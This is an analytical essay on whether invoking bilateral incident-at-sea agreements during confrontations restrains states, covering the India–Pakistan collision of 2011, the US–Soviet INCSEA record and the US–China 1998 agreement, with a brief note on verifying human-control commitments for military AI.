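# Citing bilateral agreements during live disputes: whether it restrains states, and whether it could work for AI

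## What it means to cite an agreement during a confrontation

Governments that distrust each other still sign agreements about how their ships, aircraft and soldiers should behave when they meet, and about whom to call when something goes wrong. When something does, each side often accuses the other of breaking the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a well-known agreement of this kind in 1972, so there are more than fifty years of cases in which to check whether such accusations have any effect. If states make promises to each other about military AI, it will also matter whether an accusation can do any good when a breach may leave nothing for the other side to see.

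On 16 June 2011, the Indian warship INS Godavari and the Pakistani warship PNS Babur brushed against each other in the Gulf of Aden. The Babur was escorting the MV Suez, a merchant ship that Somali pirates had just released after ten months, and the Godavari had approached to check on the crew, some of whom were Indian. Pakistan complained the next day. *Protest lodged on incident at sea* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011) blamed the Godavari for "dangerous maneuvers" and alleged a serious violation of the international rules on safe conduct at sea and of a 1991 agreement between the two countries on advance notice of military exercises. India replied on 18 June with its own protest, which NDTV (2011) printed in full. It said the Babur had made the risky manoeuvres and violated the international collision regulations and Article 10 of the same 1991 agreement.

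Invocation means citing an existing agreement to the other party during a dispute, in public or in private, to object to that party's conduct or to justify one's own. When both parties judge each other's conduct by the same agreement and cite it, as India and Pakistan did, the practice is called reciprocal reference. Treaty lawyers also use "invoke" more narrowly, to mean claiming a legal ground for ending or suspending a treaty, though most invocations don't go nearly that far.

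### The agreements and their legal weight

An incident agreement sets rules for encounters between two states' forces, such as safe distances. The usual model is the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each navy promised to avoid collisions, to keep out of the other's formations, and not to stage mock attacks on the other's ships or shine lights at their bridges. A crisis channel is a standing line of communication between two governments or militaries for use when an incident occurs. One document can contain both. The 1972 agreement also routes information about incidents through the naval attachés in each capital and provides for an annual review meeting.

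The 1972 agreement is a confidence-building measure, a step (usually voluntary) that reduces the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. It left the size and armament of both fleets alone. A typical complaint under an incident agreement like this one is therefore about what a captain did on a particular occasion, rather than about what a state owns, as it would be under an arms control treaty.

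Agreements do not always fit the incident. The title of the 1991 agreement refers to notice of exercises and troop movements, but both governments applied it to a scrape between two ships escorting a freighter. If either had replied that the agreement did not cover the case, they would have had a scope dispute, which is a disagreement over whether an agreement covers the place, vehicle or act in question.

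Agreements also differ in legal force. A treaty binds its parties under international law, but many understandings between militaries are memoranda that their signatories never meant to be binding. The two can be hard to tell apart, and the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that drafts and clarifies international law, is still working on how to do so. In June, Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the latest position of the Commission's drafting committee, which is that the participants' intention decides whether an agreement is binding. A clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be bound, though other provisions may contradict it. Where the text is silent, a reader has to weigh all the signs together, and the title "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the matter. These conclusions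 are provisional, and the Commission has yet to work out its list of signs.

### What an injured party may lawfully do

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), sets out general rules for treaties. Under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke the breach as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. This is a high bar, because a material breach is either an unlawful repudiation of the whole treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. One careless turn by a frigate would probably not qualify, but repeated, deliberate mock attacks might if the agreement exists to prevent them.

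The procedure is deliberately slow, because Article 65 requires the complaining state to notify the other of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months for an objection, except in cases of special urgency. If the other state objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. During a suspension, neither state has to perform the suspended obligations, but Article 72 forbids both from obstructing the treaty's resumption. A government can also simply declare that it will stop applying an agreement, or stop meeting under it, for the time being, and in ordinary political usage this counts as suspension whether or not the government followed the Convention's steps.

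Countermeasures are the other remedy. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to the other state, but which the law excuses because that state broke the law first. The International Law Commission (2001) distinguished this carefully from Article 60. Suspending a treaty changes what the parties owe each other; a state taking countermeasures still owes the obligation and withholds performance to get the other side to comply. The Commission attached conditions:

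- The measure may not involve force, and it may target only the state responsible for the breach.
- It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, because its purpose is to bring the other state back into compliance and not to punish it.
- It must be in proportion. In the words of the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, it must be "commensurate with the injury suffered".
- The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

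The obligation a state withholds need not be the one the other side broke, although a closely related one is easier to defend as proportionate. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that the article recognising this right is generally considered to reflect custom, or law that binds states without a treaty. A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, because if it has misjudged the facts and there was no breach, it becomes the wrongdoer.

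Both remedies therefore start with invocation, which is a notification to the other side in one case and a demand in the other. A government has to do this before it can lawfully take stronger action under either remedy.

A non-binding memorandum offers neither remedy, since breaking it is not in itself unlawful. The disappointed side also needs them less, because it can stop observing the memorandum whenever it likes. It can also use retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as cutting back diplomatic contacts or withdrawing voluntary aid. An act that violates a memorandum may also violate something binding. India and Pakistan both cited the collision regulations alongside their bilateral agreement, which gave each complaint a second basis.

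### How citing might restrain anyone

There are four ways in which an invocation could plausibly change what the other side does.

By citing an agreement during a confrontation, a state can signal that it is keeping track of violations and may give up the agreement in response. This threat should work only if the accused state values the agreement and believes the accuser would give it up.

A citation also reminds both sides where the limits lie. It is most useful when a captain or local commander has not understood how close is too close, and much less useful against deliberate provocation. It helps to cite the specific provision. When Russia complained about the American destroyer USS Gravely in the Mediterranean in June 2016, it named article 3 of the 1972 agreement, which covers ships operating near each other, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Contacts Moscow About US Destroyer's Encounter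 With Russian Ship* (2016).

Citing an agreement also puts pressure on the accused state to justify itself. In the Gravely case, the Americans could have ignored the complaint, but they answered it in detail. *US: Russia Used False Signals in Mediterranean Sea Incident* (Shalal, 2016) quotes a US European Command spokesman as saying that the Russian frigate had raised the "ball-diamond-ball", three shapes on the mast that mean a ship cannot manoeuvre freely. He said the signal was false because the frigate then matched the Gravely's changes of course and speed. The two governments also disagreed about the distance between the ships, which AFP's *Russia, US warships in ‘dangerous’ encounter* (2016) gives as 315 yards (288 metres) according to the Americans and 60 to 70 metres according to the Russians. But both governments accepted the same rules, and they were arguing about facts of a kind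 that radar and video record.

Finally, a citation can move the dispute to specialists. A complaint under the 1972 agreement can go to naval officers who know what a safe passing distance is and who will meet again next year. The Pentagon told Sputnik that it was following up on the Gravely encounter through military channels. In 2011 India's defence ministry summoned the naval adviser at the Pakistani High Commission a day before the diplomats lodged their protest.

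The objection to all of this is that citing an agreement is only talk. A state gives up almost nothing by doing it, and a guilty state can do it as easily as an innocent one. The 2011 protests are good evidence for the objection, because the two sides cited the same text in support of contradictory accounts, and a reader who had only the protests could not tell who was at fault. Citing an agreement may even make things worse. The Hindu described the 2011 exchange at the time as "fast turning into a war of words". In 2016 the Russian defence ministry used its complaint partly to get back at the Pentagon for calling Russian pilots unprofessional, which suggests that the complaint was meant for an audience well beyond the US Navy.

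Citing an agreement can affect a confrontation when the other side learns from it what will happen next, even though the objection is right that the words have no force of their own. Scholars of compliance have long disagreed about whether agreements restrain states at all or whether states sign only what they already meant to do. The logic of the threat is a narrower question, and it is easy to set out with a small game.

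### A game in which every breach is seen

Two states have an agreement. In each round, each state either complies or cheats without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers measure how well a state does in a round, which depends on both choices.

| | The other complies | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| This state complies | 3 | 0 |
| This state cheats | 5 | 1 |

If the two states play only once, both cheat. Cheating earns a state 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats, so it is better either way. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and citing the agreement would not change the outcome in a single round.

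Now suppose the rounds continue with no fixed end, and each state gives the next round a weight *w* between 0 and 1 relative to the present one. A state that cares a lot about the future and expects the relationship to last has a *w* near 1. Suppose both states follow a harsh rule: comply until someone cheats, then never comply again.

A state that always complies collects 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A state that cheats now collects 5 once and 1 in every round afterwards, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Complying is at least as good when

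3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is how much more a state gains today by cheating than by complying, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating unpunished and the payoff without the agreement. If *w* is 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, so the agreement holds. If *w* is 0.4, complying is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so it fails.

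Ending cooperation for good over one breach is an extreme threat. Carrying it out also hurts the injured state, whose payoff drops from 3 to 1 along with the offender's, so that state has a reason to forgive. The law favours milder responses, as suspensions and countermeasures are supposed to be reversible, but these deter less. If the injured state stops complying for only two rounds, the cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. Complying is then at least as good as cheating only if *w* + *w*² is at least 1, which requires a *w* of at least about 0.62. If the suspension lasts a single round, no *w* below 1 is enough. For a short, proportionate suspension to work, the partner has to care more about the future.

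Citing has no obvious role in this game, since both players already know what happened and what the rule is. Real governments are less sure of each other. A government that cites an agreement tells the other side that it saw the act, that it considers the act a breach, and that the next round may go differently. This is a reason to expect citing to work best when both sides gain from keeping the agreement and the accuser can credibly respond to a breach.

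The figure of 0.5 rests on the assumption that every breach is seen. If some breaches go unnoticed, the expected penalty shrinks and states must be more patient for the agreement to survive. This harder case bears directly on AI. Even a plain physical incident may satisfy the assumption only in part. Everyone agreed that the Godavari and the Babur had touched, but the governments disputed which state, if any, was responsible. Without a video shot by one of the Babur's crew, there would have been only the two protests. After watching it, Vasan (2011), in *Case Study of MV Suez and Anti Piracy Operations*, concluded that the Babur had come up from behind and brushed the Godavari's safety nets. That verdict might be expected from a retired Indian commodore, but Vasan also held the Godavari "equally to blame" for not making contact with a ship that was already on the scene.

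Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping its promise, by inspection, records or technical means. At sea, cameras and radar already in use collect much of this evidence. A human-control commitment is a promise that people, not AI systems, will make a given class of military decisions. Routine observation doesn't provide similar evidence for this kind of promise, because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer or software made the decision.

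### Four questions for any case

Restraint after a complaint does not show that the complaint caused it. Four questions help to separate the two:

- What was cited? (Which agreement, which article, and was it binding?)
- Through which channel did the complaint go: the press, diplomats, officers, or several at once?
- What changed afterwards, in conduct or in the rules?
- What else could explain the change?

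Within about two days of the 2011 collision, both governments had cited the 1991 agreement and the collision regulations through diplomats, a naval adviser and the press. That August, in a written answer to the lower house of India's parliament, the defence minister mentioned only the violation of navigation rules, not the bilateral agreement (Lok Sabha, *Damage to INS Godavari*, 2011).

Much seemed to change after the collision. A week later, the two foreign secretaries met in Islamabad and agreed to hold expert meetings on nuclear and conventional confidence-building measures, according to the *Joint Statement* (2011) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They also discussed a pact to prevent "situations at sea". Dawn's *Pakistan and India resume conventional CBM talks* (2011) reported that Pakistan suggested an agreement on incidents at sea when the experts met in December.

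The June meeting can't be credited to the collision and the protests, because it was part of a peace dialogue that India and Pakistan had already resumed. DNA's *India, Pakistan discuss proposed pact to prevent situations at sea* (2011) quoted an Indian official as saying that India's draft of the pact had come up at previous meetings. The two governments had promised each other an incidents-at-sea agreement in 1999, according to a paper from Dalhousie University (2012). At most, the collision and the protests may have increased Pakistan's interest by December, but the prime ministers' meeting in the Maldives the month before explains that at least as well. The two governments had still not concluded the agreement when the 2012 paper appeared, and another paper from Dalhousie University attributes the draft's slow progress to the political atmosphere.

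## The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 to the present

The obvious model for the pact that India and Pakistan kept discussing was the first agreement on incidents at sea, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972. Their forces had harassed each other with growing confidence for the previous two decades.

At first the deadliest encounters happened in the air. Air duels killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators between 1945 and 1960, according to the naval historian David Winkler (quoted in Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began to operate far from home. Winkler's paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) describes Soviet crews aiming weapons at American carrier groups, firing flares, dazzling them with searchlights and steering dangerously close while the carriers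 launched aircraft or took on supplies. The Americans harassed the Soviets too. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy in 1972, admitted that "it took two to play the game", and the Soviets objected above all to jets flying low over their ships.

On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. Washington protested at once to the Soviet chargé d'affaires, but the next day another Soviet destroyer hit the Walker. These protests are a useful baseline because there was no incident agreement to cite. The first protest did not prevent the second collision, though a day may have been too short for new orders to reach the ships. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks in April 1968.

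Moscow took more than two and a half years to accept. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions and kept the talks out of politics. The main obstacle was a Soviet demand for fixed minimum distances between the two sides' forces. The Americans refused, partly because they gathered intelligence by getting close to Soviet ships, and partly because a fixed distance might set an awkward precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way. The historian Moss writes in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Moscow gave in on the promise that it could raise the matter again.

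### What the two navies promised

The agreement is binding. It entered into force on the day of signature, and the US government printed it in its official treaty series as the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. The rules for captains and pilots, which Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, and the Federation of American Scientists both summarise, include these:

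- Ships stay well clear of each other by following the ordinary rules of the road at sea, and they avoid manoeuvring in busy waters where recognised traffic lanes are in force.
- Crews don't aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or launch objects towards them. Pilots don't make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Surveillance ships may watch the other fleet, but from a distance that avoids the risk of collision, and without "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they are watching.
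- Ships manoeuvring near one another use accepted international signals, and they warn the other side's vessels when submarines are exercising nearby.

Besides setting up the attaché channel and the annual review, the agreement calls on each side to announce, normally three to five days ahead, any planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft. The first review, in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each side promised not to stage mock attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

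The ban on mock attacks addresses the worst danger. Moss points out that American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, and a crew pretending to aim looks exactly like one that means to fire. The agreement's main weakness is that it sets no minimum distances. "Well clear" is a matter of judgement, so in the 2016 dispute over USS Gravely, agreeing on the distance between the two ships would not have settled whether they were too close. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that year about the lack of a set distance. Moss is sympathetic, at least for aircraft, because radar and GPS now make distances easy to measure. The US Navy still prefers the general standard, though some of the Americans who attended the reviews told Winkler that the Soviet proposal for fixed distances had probably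 been an honest attempt to deal with a real problem.

### One complaint, from the Barents Sea to Moscow

In spring 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that by the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft violated the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

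Admiral Thomas Hayward, by then the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, which was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against it. He warned that the Soviets could say a postponement breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review was the agreement's own means of redress, and the United States had violations to complain about. Cifrino won the argument, and the American delegation went to Moscow and raised the Harlan County incident.

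The complaint's effect is hard to judge. There were six incidents in the eight days before 19 April and two in the eight days after, but the exercises may simply have been winding down, and Winkler doesn't record the Soviet delegation's reply. Better evidence that the reviews worked, covering several years of them, comes from Navy Secretary John Lehman. He said at a 1983 news conference that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans would bring it up at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". He added that the Soviets had objected to the way American aircraft joined up on their bombers, and that the US Navy had changed its procedures to suit them. This makes his claim about the Soviets more believable, since a navy secretary had little reason to invent an American concession.

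### Why the reviews stayed technical and private

Before the first review, Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel, who led the American side, told his delegation not to posture or fish for secrets, to listen as much as they talked, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. Winkler quotes his instructions at length in *Trust Began with a Lie*.

A narrow agenda gave the officers questions they could answer, such as whether a ship had signalled its turn. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, distinguish the technical risk of ships manoeuvring close together at speed from the political act of using an encounter to challenge a state's interpretation of the law. They warn that a technical incident can become political when the reason for the encounter is in dispute. Naval officers could address the technical risk without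 having authority over the political issues.

Privacy made it easier to concede a point. Winkler found that Soviet delegations were willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules, which they would probably not have done in public. Privacy also helped protect the meetings from tensions in the wider relationship. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans declined the lavish hospitality that had accompanied earlier reviews. Their Soviet counterparts were rather hurt and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The talks continued, however, and were still cordial in 1983.

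The Soviet Navy had its own reason to protect the agreement. It had long ranked low among the Soviet armed services, but it was the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on several US delegations, thought the Soviet Navy saw the agreement as setting it apart from the other services, while the Americans saw it as technical. In terms of the game in the first section, the Soviet Navy put a high weight on the next round.

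Because so much of this was kept private, outsiders have to rely on the participants' accounts of what happened. Most of these accounts come from American officers, and many come through one historian.

### Four confrontations

The US Sixth Fleet and the Soviet Mediterranean squadron faced each other during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when the agreement was seventeen months old. In *A Tale of Two Fleets*, Goldstein and Zhukov (2004) consider this the most severe maritime crisis of the Cold War. Using Russian memoirs, interviews and the unpublished journal of a former squadron chief of staff, they concluded that the squadron was on the verge of intervening and much readier to fight than earlier scholars had believed. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, judges that the agreement passed its first major test in this war.

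If the squadron was that close to fighting, its good behaviour is more impressive than it used to look. But two heavily armed fleets at close quarters had strong reasons to avoid an accident even without an agreement. The Soviet Navy was also not scrupulous about agreements in general. The Montreux Convention of 1936 required eight days' notice before warships passed through the Turkish Straits, and the Soviets got round this by declaring passages in advance that they might not need. On 11 October a group of warships went through on a declared port visit to Italy and later joined the squadron. The Soviet Navy probably kept the rules that also protected its own ships. This episode is the weakest of the four as evidence about citing agreements, because Winkler's verdict is about how the fleets behaved, not what any complaint achieved.

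The strongest case is the search for the wreck of Korean Air Lines flight 007. Soviet forces shot down the airliner west of Sakhalin Island on 1 September 1983, and Soviet ships then tried to interfere with the American and Japanese search vessels. The United States protested through the procedure set out in the agreement. Admiral Foley, who had been ready to delay the review over the Harlan County three years earlier, now commanded the Pacific Fleet. According to Foley, the American message was "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the Soviets stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, a veteran of many reviews, remembered the Soviet delegation at the 1984 meeting as open about what its ships had done and anxious to save the agreement.

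In this case, a specific complaint went through the proper channel, and the people involved credited it with changing Soviet conduct. Their explanation is plausible because Foley's message contained an implied threat to an agreement that the Soviet Navy prized. But all the testimony is American, and both admirals spoke from memory. The Soviet Union had also just killed a planeload of civilians, drawing worldwide attention, and had good reason to avoid a second scandal over the wreckage. The protest probably helped and may have been decisive, but Foley's account can't rule out that the harassment would have stopped anyway.

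The Black Sea bumping of February 1988 went very differently. The cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron sailed within 7 and 9 miles of the Soviet Union's Crimean coast, inside the 12 miles of territorial waters that Moscow claimed. According to the Pentagon, a Soviet captain warned them off by radio and said he was authorised to "strike" them. Two Soviet ships then bumped them. The damage was slight, and the American ships stayed inside the claimed boundary for more than an hour afterwards. "Kremlin Issues Protest in Black Sea Encounter", in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported the arguments that followed. The Soviet foreign ministry summoned the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, to receive a protest. The Pentagon replied that its ships had a right of innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a state's territorial sea if they do no harm there. A Soviet admiral answered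 that Soviet law recognised no such right in those waters.

In the newspaper's account, neither government cited the 1972 agreement. The agreement covered the high seas, and in the Soviet view the ships were in Soviet waters. The United States recognised only a 3-mile limit, so in its view the ships were on the high seas and the collision rules protected them. But the purpose of the voyage was to establish a right of passage through territorial waters, and a complaint under the agreement would not have served that purpose. The U.S. Navy's *Annotated Supplement to The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (1989) explains the policy behind such voyages. If seafaring states go along with an excessive claim, it may in time become binding on them, so they must both protest against it and sail through the waters claimed. Because both governments were determined to make a legal point,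 there was little for naval officers to settle between themselves.

New rules ended the dispute. In December 1988 the United States extended its own territorial sea, and the two governments then negotiated a joint interpretation of the law on innocent passage. In June 1989 they also signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which commits them to end any resulting incident quickly and peacefully (United Nations, 1990). Relations were improving fast by then, as the Soviet spokesman had acknowledged on the day of the protest, and that must have made both documents easier to write.

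The last of the four episodes took place in the Baltic on 12 April 2016, when two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft made a series of low, close passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook. Russian aircraft had done much the same to the ship in the Black Sea two years before. Attribution was no problem, since the passes were easy to photograph and film. The agreement's text also supported the American position, because it requires pilots to use the greatest caution near the other party's ships and forbids mock attacks. Eight weeks later, on 8 June, the two navies held their annual review in Moscow. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) gives recent Russian intercepts and encounters with ships as examples of what these reviews discuss, but it does not report what either side conceded.

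If the Americans complained in Moscow, the effect did not last. Russia made its own complaint about USS Gravely that same month. In February 2017 Russian aircraft made several low passes over USS Porter in the Black Sea, and Moss reports that one came within 200 yards of the ship at more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter flew within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. Winkler, writing in the spring of 2016, had called the Donald Cook passes and a barrel roll over an American reconnaissance plane rare hiccups. That looks too hopeful given the events of the next year and a half. The difference from 1983 may be who wanted the encounters. The Soviet Navy stood to lose the agreement and could call its ships off. Passes like those of 2016 look more like deliberate signals to NATO, which a reminder of the rules does little to stop.

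### Did incidents fall, and was it the agreement?

The agreement has an excellent reputation. A National Defense University study of Chinese harassment of American ships and aircraft takes the agreement's success as its starting point. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Winkler writes that they dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade. These judgements come from well-placed people, but without yearly figures.

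The published numbers don't fill the gap. According to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's 2017 book lists some 250 adversarial encounters. The list depends on which cases left a record in the archives, so it can't give a reliable rate for either period. Global Zero (2018), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, analysed 331 later incidents between Russia and the West, including 142 air intercepts, 97 of them over the Baltic. That count covers the air forces of many countries, most of which were never party to the 1972 agreement, so it can't be compared with the US Navy's experience in 1970.

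Even a complete series of incident counts would be hard to interpret. Anthony and colleagues exclude acts meant to cause harm from their definition of a naval incident, so whether the shouldering of 1988 counts depends on what the Soviet captains intended. Interpretation also depends on how often the fleets met. Winkler's dissertation describes several quiet years in the 1970s before changes in American strategy brought the two fleets into more contact. Forty incidents in a year of constant shadowing could reflect better seamanship than twenty in a year when the fleets hardly met. An attaché channel may also increase the number of reports, because it gives captains somewhere to send them.

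If incidents did fall, as everyone involved believed, the obvious rival explanation is détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the early 1970s. Détente helps to explain why the agreement exists, but does much less to explain why it kept working. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement's parent documents on détente and arms control at the same summit, and two governments trying to get along would probably have restrained their navies without a special text. But if détente were the only cause, conduct should have returned to what it was in the 1960s once détente collapsed. The Harlan County incidents suggest that it did get worse for a time in 1980. Yet Lehman still described this part of the relationship as "getting better rather than worse" in 1983, one of the worst years of the Cold War, and Winkler's dissertation finds that the two forces' behaviour stayed correct and professional through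 the 1980s, with small exceptions.

More experienced crews are a better explanation for the decline. During the first round of talks in October 1971, the American delegation met a young Soviet commander whose hands were shaking. A senior Soviet captain took one of the Americans, Captain Robert Congdon, aside and explained that the navy had grown so fast that it had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties. Its leaders worried that some of them lacked maturity and shiphandling skill. Officers like these would have improved with practice even without the agreement, and that surely explains some of the decline. But experience builds up gradually, so it can't explain why a particular practice stopped after an annual meeting, or why Soviet ships left the searchers alone in 1983 after a protest. The Soviet captain also told Congdon that the Soviets had invited the Americans to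 "implement some controls", so the agreement may itself have helped the crews learn.

The Soviet Union also had a commercial motive. By the early 1970s its merchant fleet had a capacity of more than 13 million tons, up from 2 million at the end of the Second World War, and was exposed to American harassment. A state with that much shipping at sea gains from rules that both sides keep. This explanation is largely compatible with the agreement having mattered, because the commercial motive gave the Soviet Union a reason to take complaints seriously.

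The agreement probably reduced dangerous encounters during the Cold War, and complaints made under it were probably part of the reason. In both 1967 and 1983, Soviet ships harassed American ones in or near the Sea of Japan, and the United States promptly protested. In 1967, when there was no agreement, a second collision followed within a day, whereas in 1983 the harassment stopped. Two cases sixteen years apart are limited evidence, but they support the same conclusion as Lehman's account of the reviews.

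### Since the last review

The latest review on record took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021, forty-nine years to the day after the signing. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) adds that there was no meeting in 2020 because of the pandemic and that the previous one was in Washington in July 2019. The reviews continued after Russia annexed Crimea, even though an American law restricted military cooperation with Russia because of the annexation, but they don't seem to have survived the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Moss mentions earlier breaks of several years, but the present one has lasted more than five.

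The agreement still appears to be in force. Winkler thought in May 2022 that the invasion could justify withdrawing from it, but there is no public sign that either government has done so. Ending or suspending a treaty requires formal notice, and missing a meeting does not count as notice. The rules on collisions and mock attacks therefore still bind both navies, but they no longer have the yearly meeting where an officer had to explain a particular manoeuvre to someone who knew how ships handle.

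Russian and NATO warships have kept meeting at sea. In March 2022 Turkey closed the straits to Russian and Ukrainian warships, except those returning to their home ports, so Russia now sends ships to the eastern Mediterranean from its Northern Fleet, and NATO navies watch them throughout the voyage. Anthony and colleagues expect more close tracking as a result. Off northern Norway, however, both sides have pulled back since the invasion. Russia's Northern Fleet has stopped its provocative exercises in the Norwegian Sea, and American forces have stopped their more unusual manoeuvres in the Barents Sea. Navies can evidently restrain themselves for a while without a review, presumably because a collision during a nearby war would be so dangerous. The agreement's text is also dated. Its negotiators had crewed ships and piloted aircraft in mind, so states could dispute whether it covers drones.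 It also predates cyberattacks on warships, although some people have since proposed similar agreements for cyberspace.

Communication between the two militaries has partly recovered. AP's *US and Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026) reports that on 5 February 2026, after talks in Abu Dhabi, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military dialogue for the first time in more than four years. gCaptain's *Military meeting with Russia and Ukraine* (2026) describes a direct line between General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US forces in Europe, and General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff. The earlier break was not total, since the two defence ministers spoke for an hour in the spring of 2022. The generals' line is a crisis channel that could carry an urgent complaint about a low pass over a destroyer, but it would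 be poorly suited to details such as signal flags, which the annual review was meant to handle.

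## US–China rules for encounters at sea and in the air

In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence ministers signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, which officials usually call the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provides for meetings but, unlike the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, contains no rules for captains or pilots. The two governments added rules in 2014, in a separate, non-binding memorandum. Throughout, Washington has mostly objected to how Chinese pilots and captains behave when they meet American forces near China, while Beijing has mostly objected to the American forces being there.

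### The 1998 agreement

The two countries hold an annual meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. They take turns as host and have to agree on the agenda. Working groups of specialists study particular topics and report to the annual meeting. Either side can also ask for a special meeting about a specific concern, but the other must agree to it. Suggested topics include search and rescue, communication between ships that meet, and the interpretation of the ordinary rules of the road at sea. As in the US–Soviet reviews, the details of the talks stay confidential.

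A government could complain under this agreement that the other side wouldn't meet, but not that a fighter had flown too close, because no article covers how pilots should fly. Even the duty to meet is weak, since a party that cannot take part only has to notify the other in writing.

### The collision of April 2001

The United States formally protested to China on 28 December 2000 about dangerous intercepts of its reconnaissance aircraft. The protest seems to have had little effect. On 24 January 2001, an American crew filmed a Chinese navy F-8 fighter about 20 feet away, struggling to fly slowly enough to stay alongside. On 1 April, the same fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, a propeller-driven reconnaissance aircraft, about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese navy airfield on Hainan, and China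 held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) follows the dispute almost day by day.

China's foreign ministry said the EP-3 had "suddenly turned" into the fighter. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, replied that the EP-3 was about the size of a Boeing 737 and that such large aircraft fly straight and level, at about half a fighter's speed. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Wang had probably misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the crew.

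On 3 April President Jiang Zemin called on the United States to accept full responsibility and to stop its reconnaissance flights along China's coast. His main demand, an end to the flights, did not depend on which plane had turned. The foreign ministry added that the collision had happened above China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the shore in which a coastal state controls fishing, minerals and other natural resources. The defence ministry's first statement was milder, defending the fighters' right to track the American plane but not demanding an end to the flights.

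On 5 April the Pentagon suggested that the 1998 agreement might provide a basis for discussing the collision, but China chose not to use it. The crew went home after Ambassador Joseph Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot and for landing without verbal clearance. In the letter, the United States accepted no blame for the collision but acknowledged that China intended to raise the reconnaissance flights at a meeting on 18 April. China's foreign ministry had ruled out talks between the two militaries, and it led the Chinese side when the meeting opened in Beijing.

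China never had to explain this choice, but the agreement's wording suggests one reason. The consultations cover what each side's forces do "when operating in accordance with international law". If China had discussed the EP-3 there, it might have seemed to accept that the flight was lawful. The officers at such a meeting would also have focused on how the two aircraft were flown, where China's case was weak.

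The United States resumed its reconnaissance flights on 7 May, and the two militaries then began meeting under the agreement again. They held a special meeting on Guam in September 2001 and a working group in Beijing in December. The annual meeting in April 2002 was only the third since 1998, according to the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2002).

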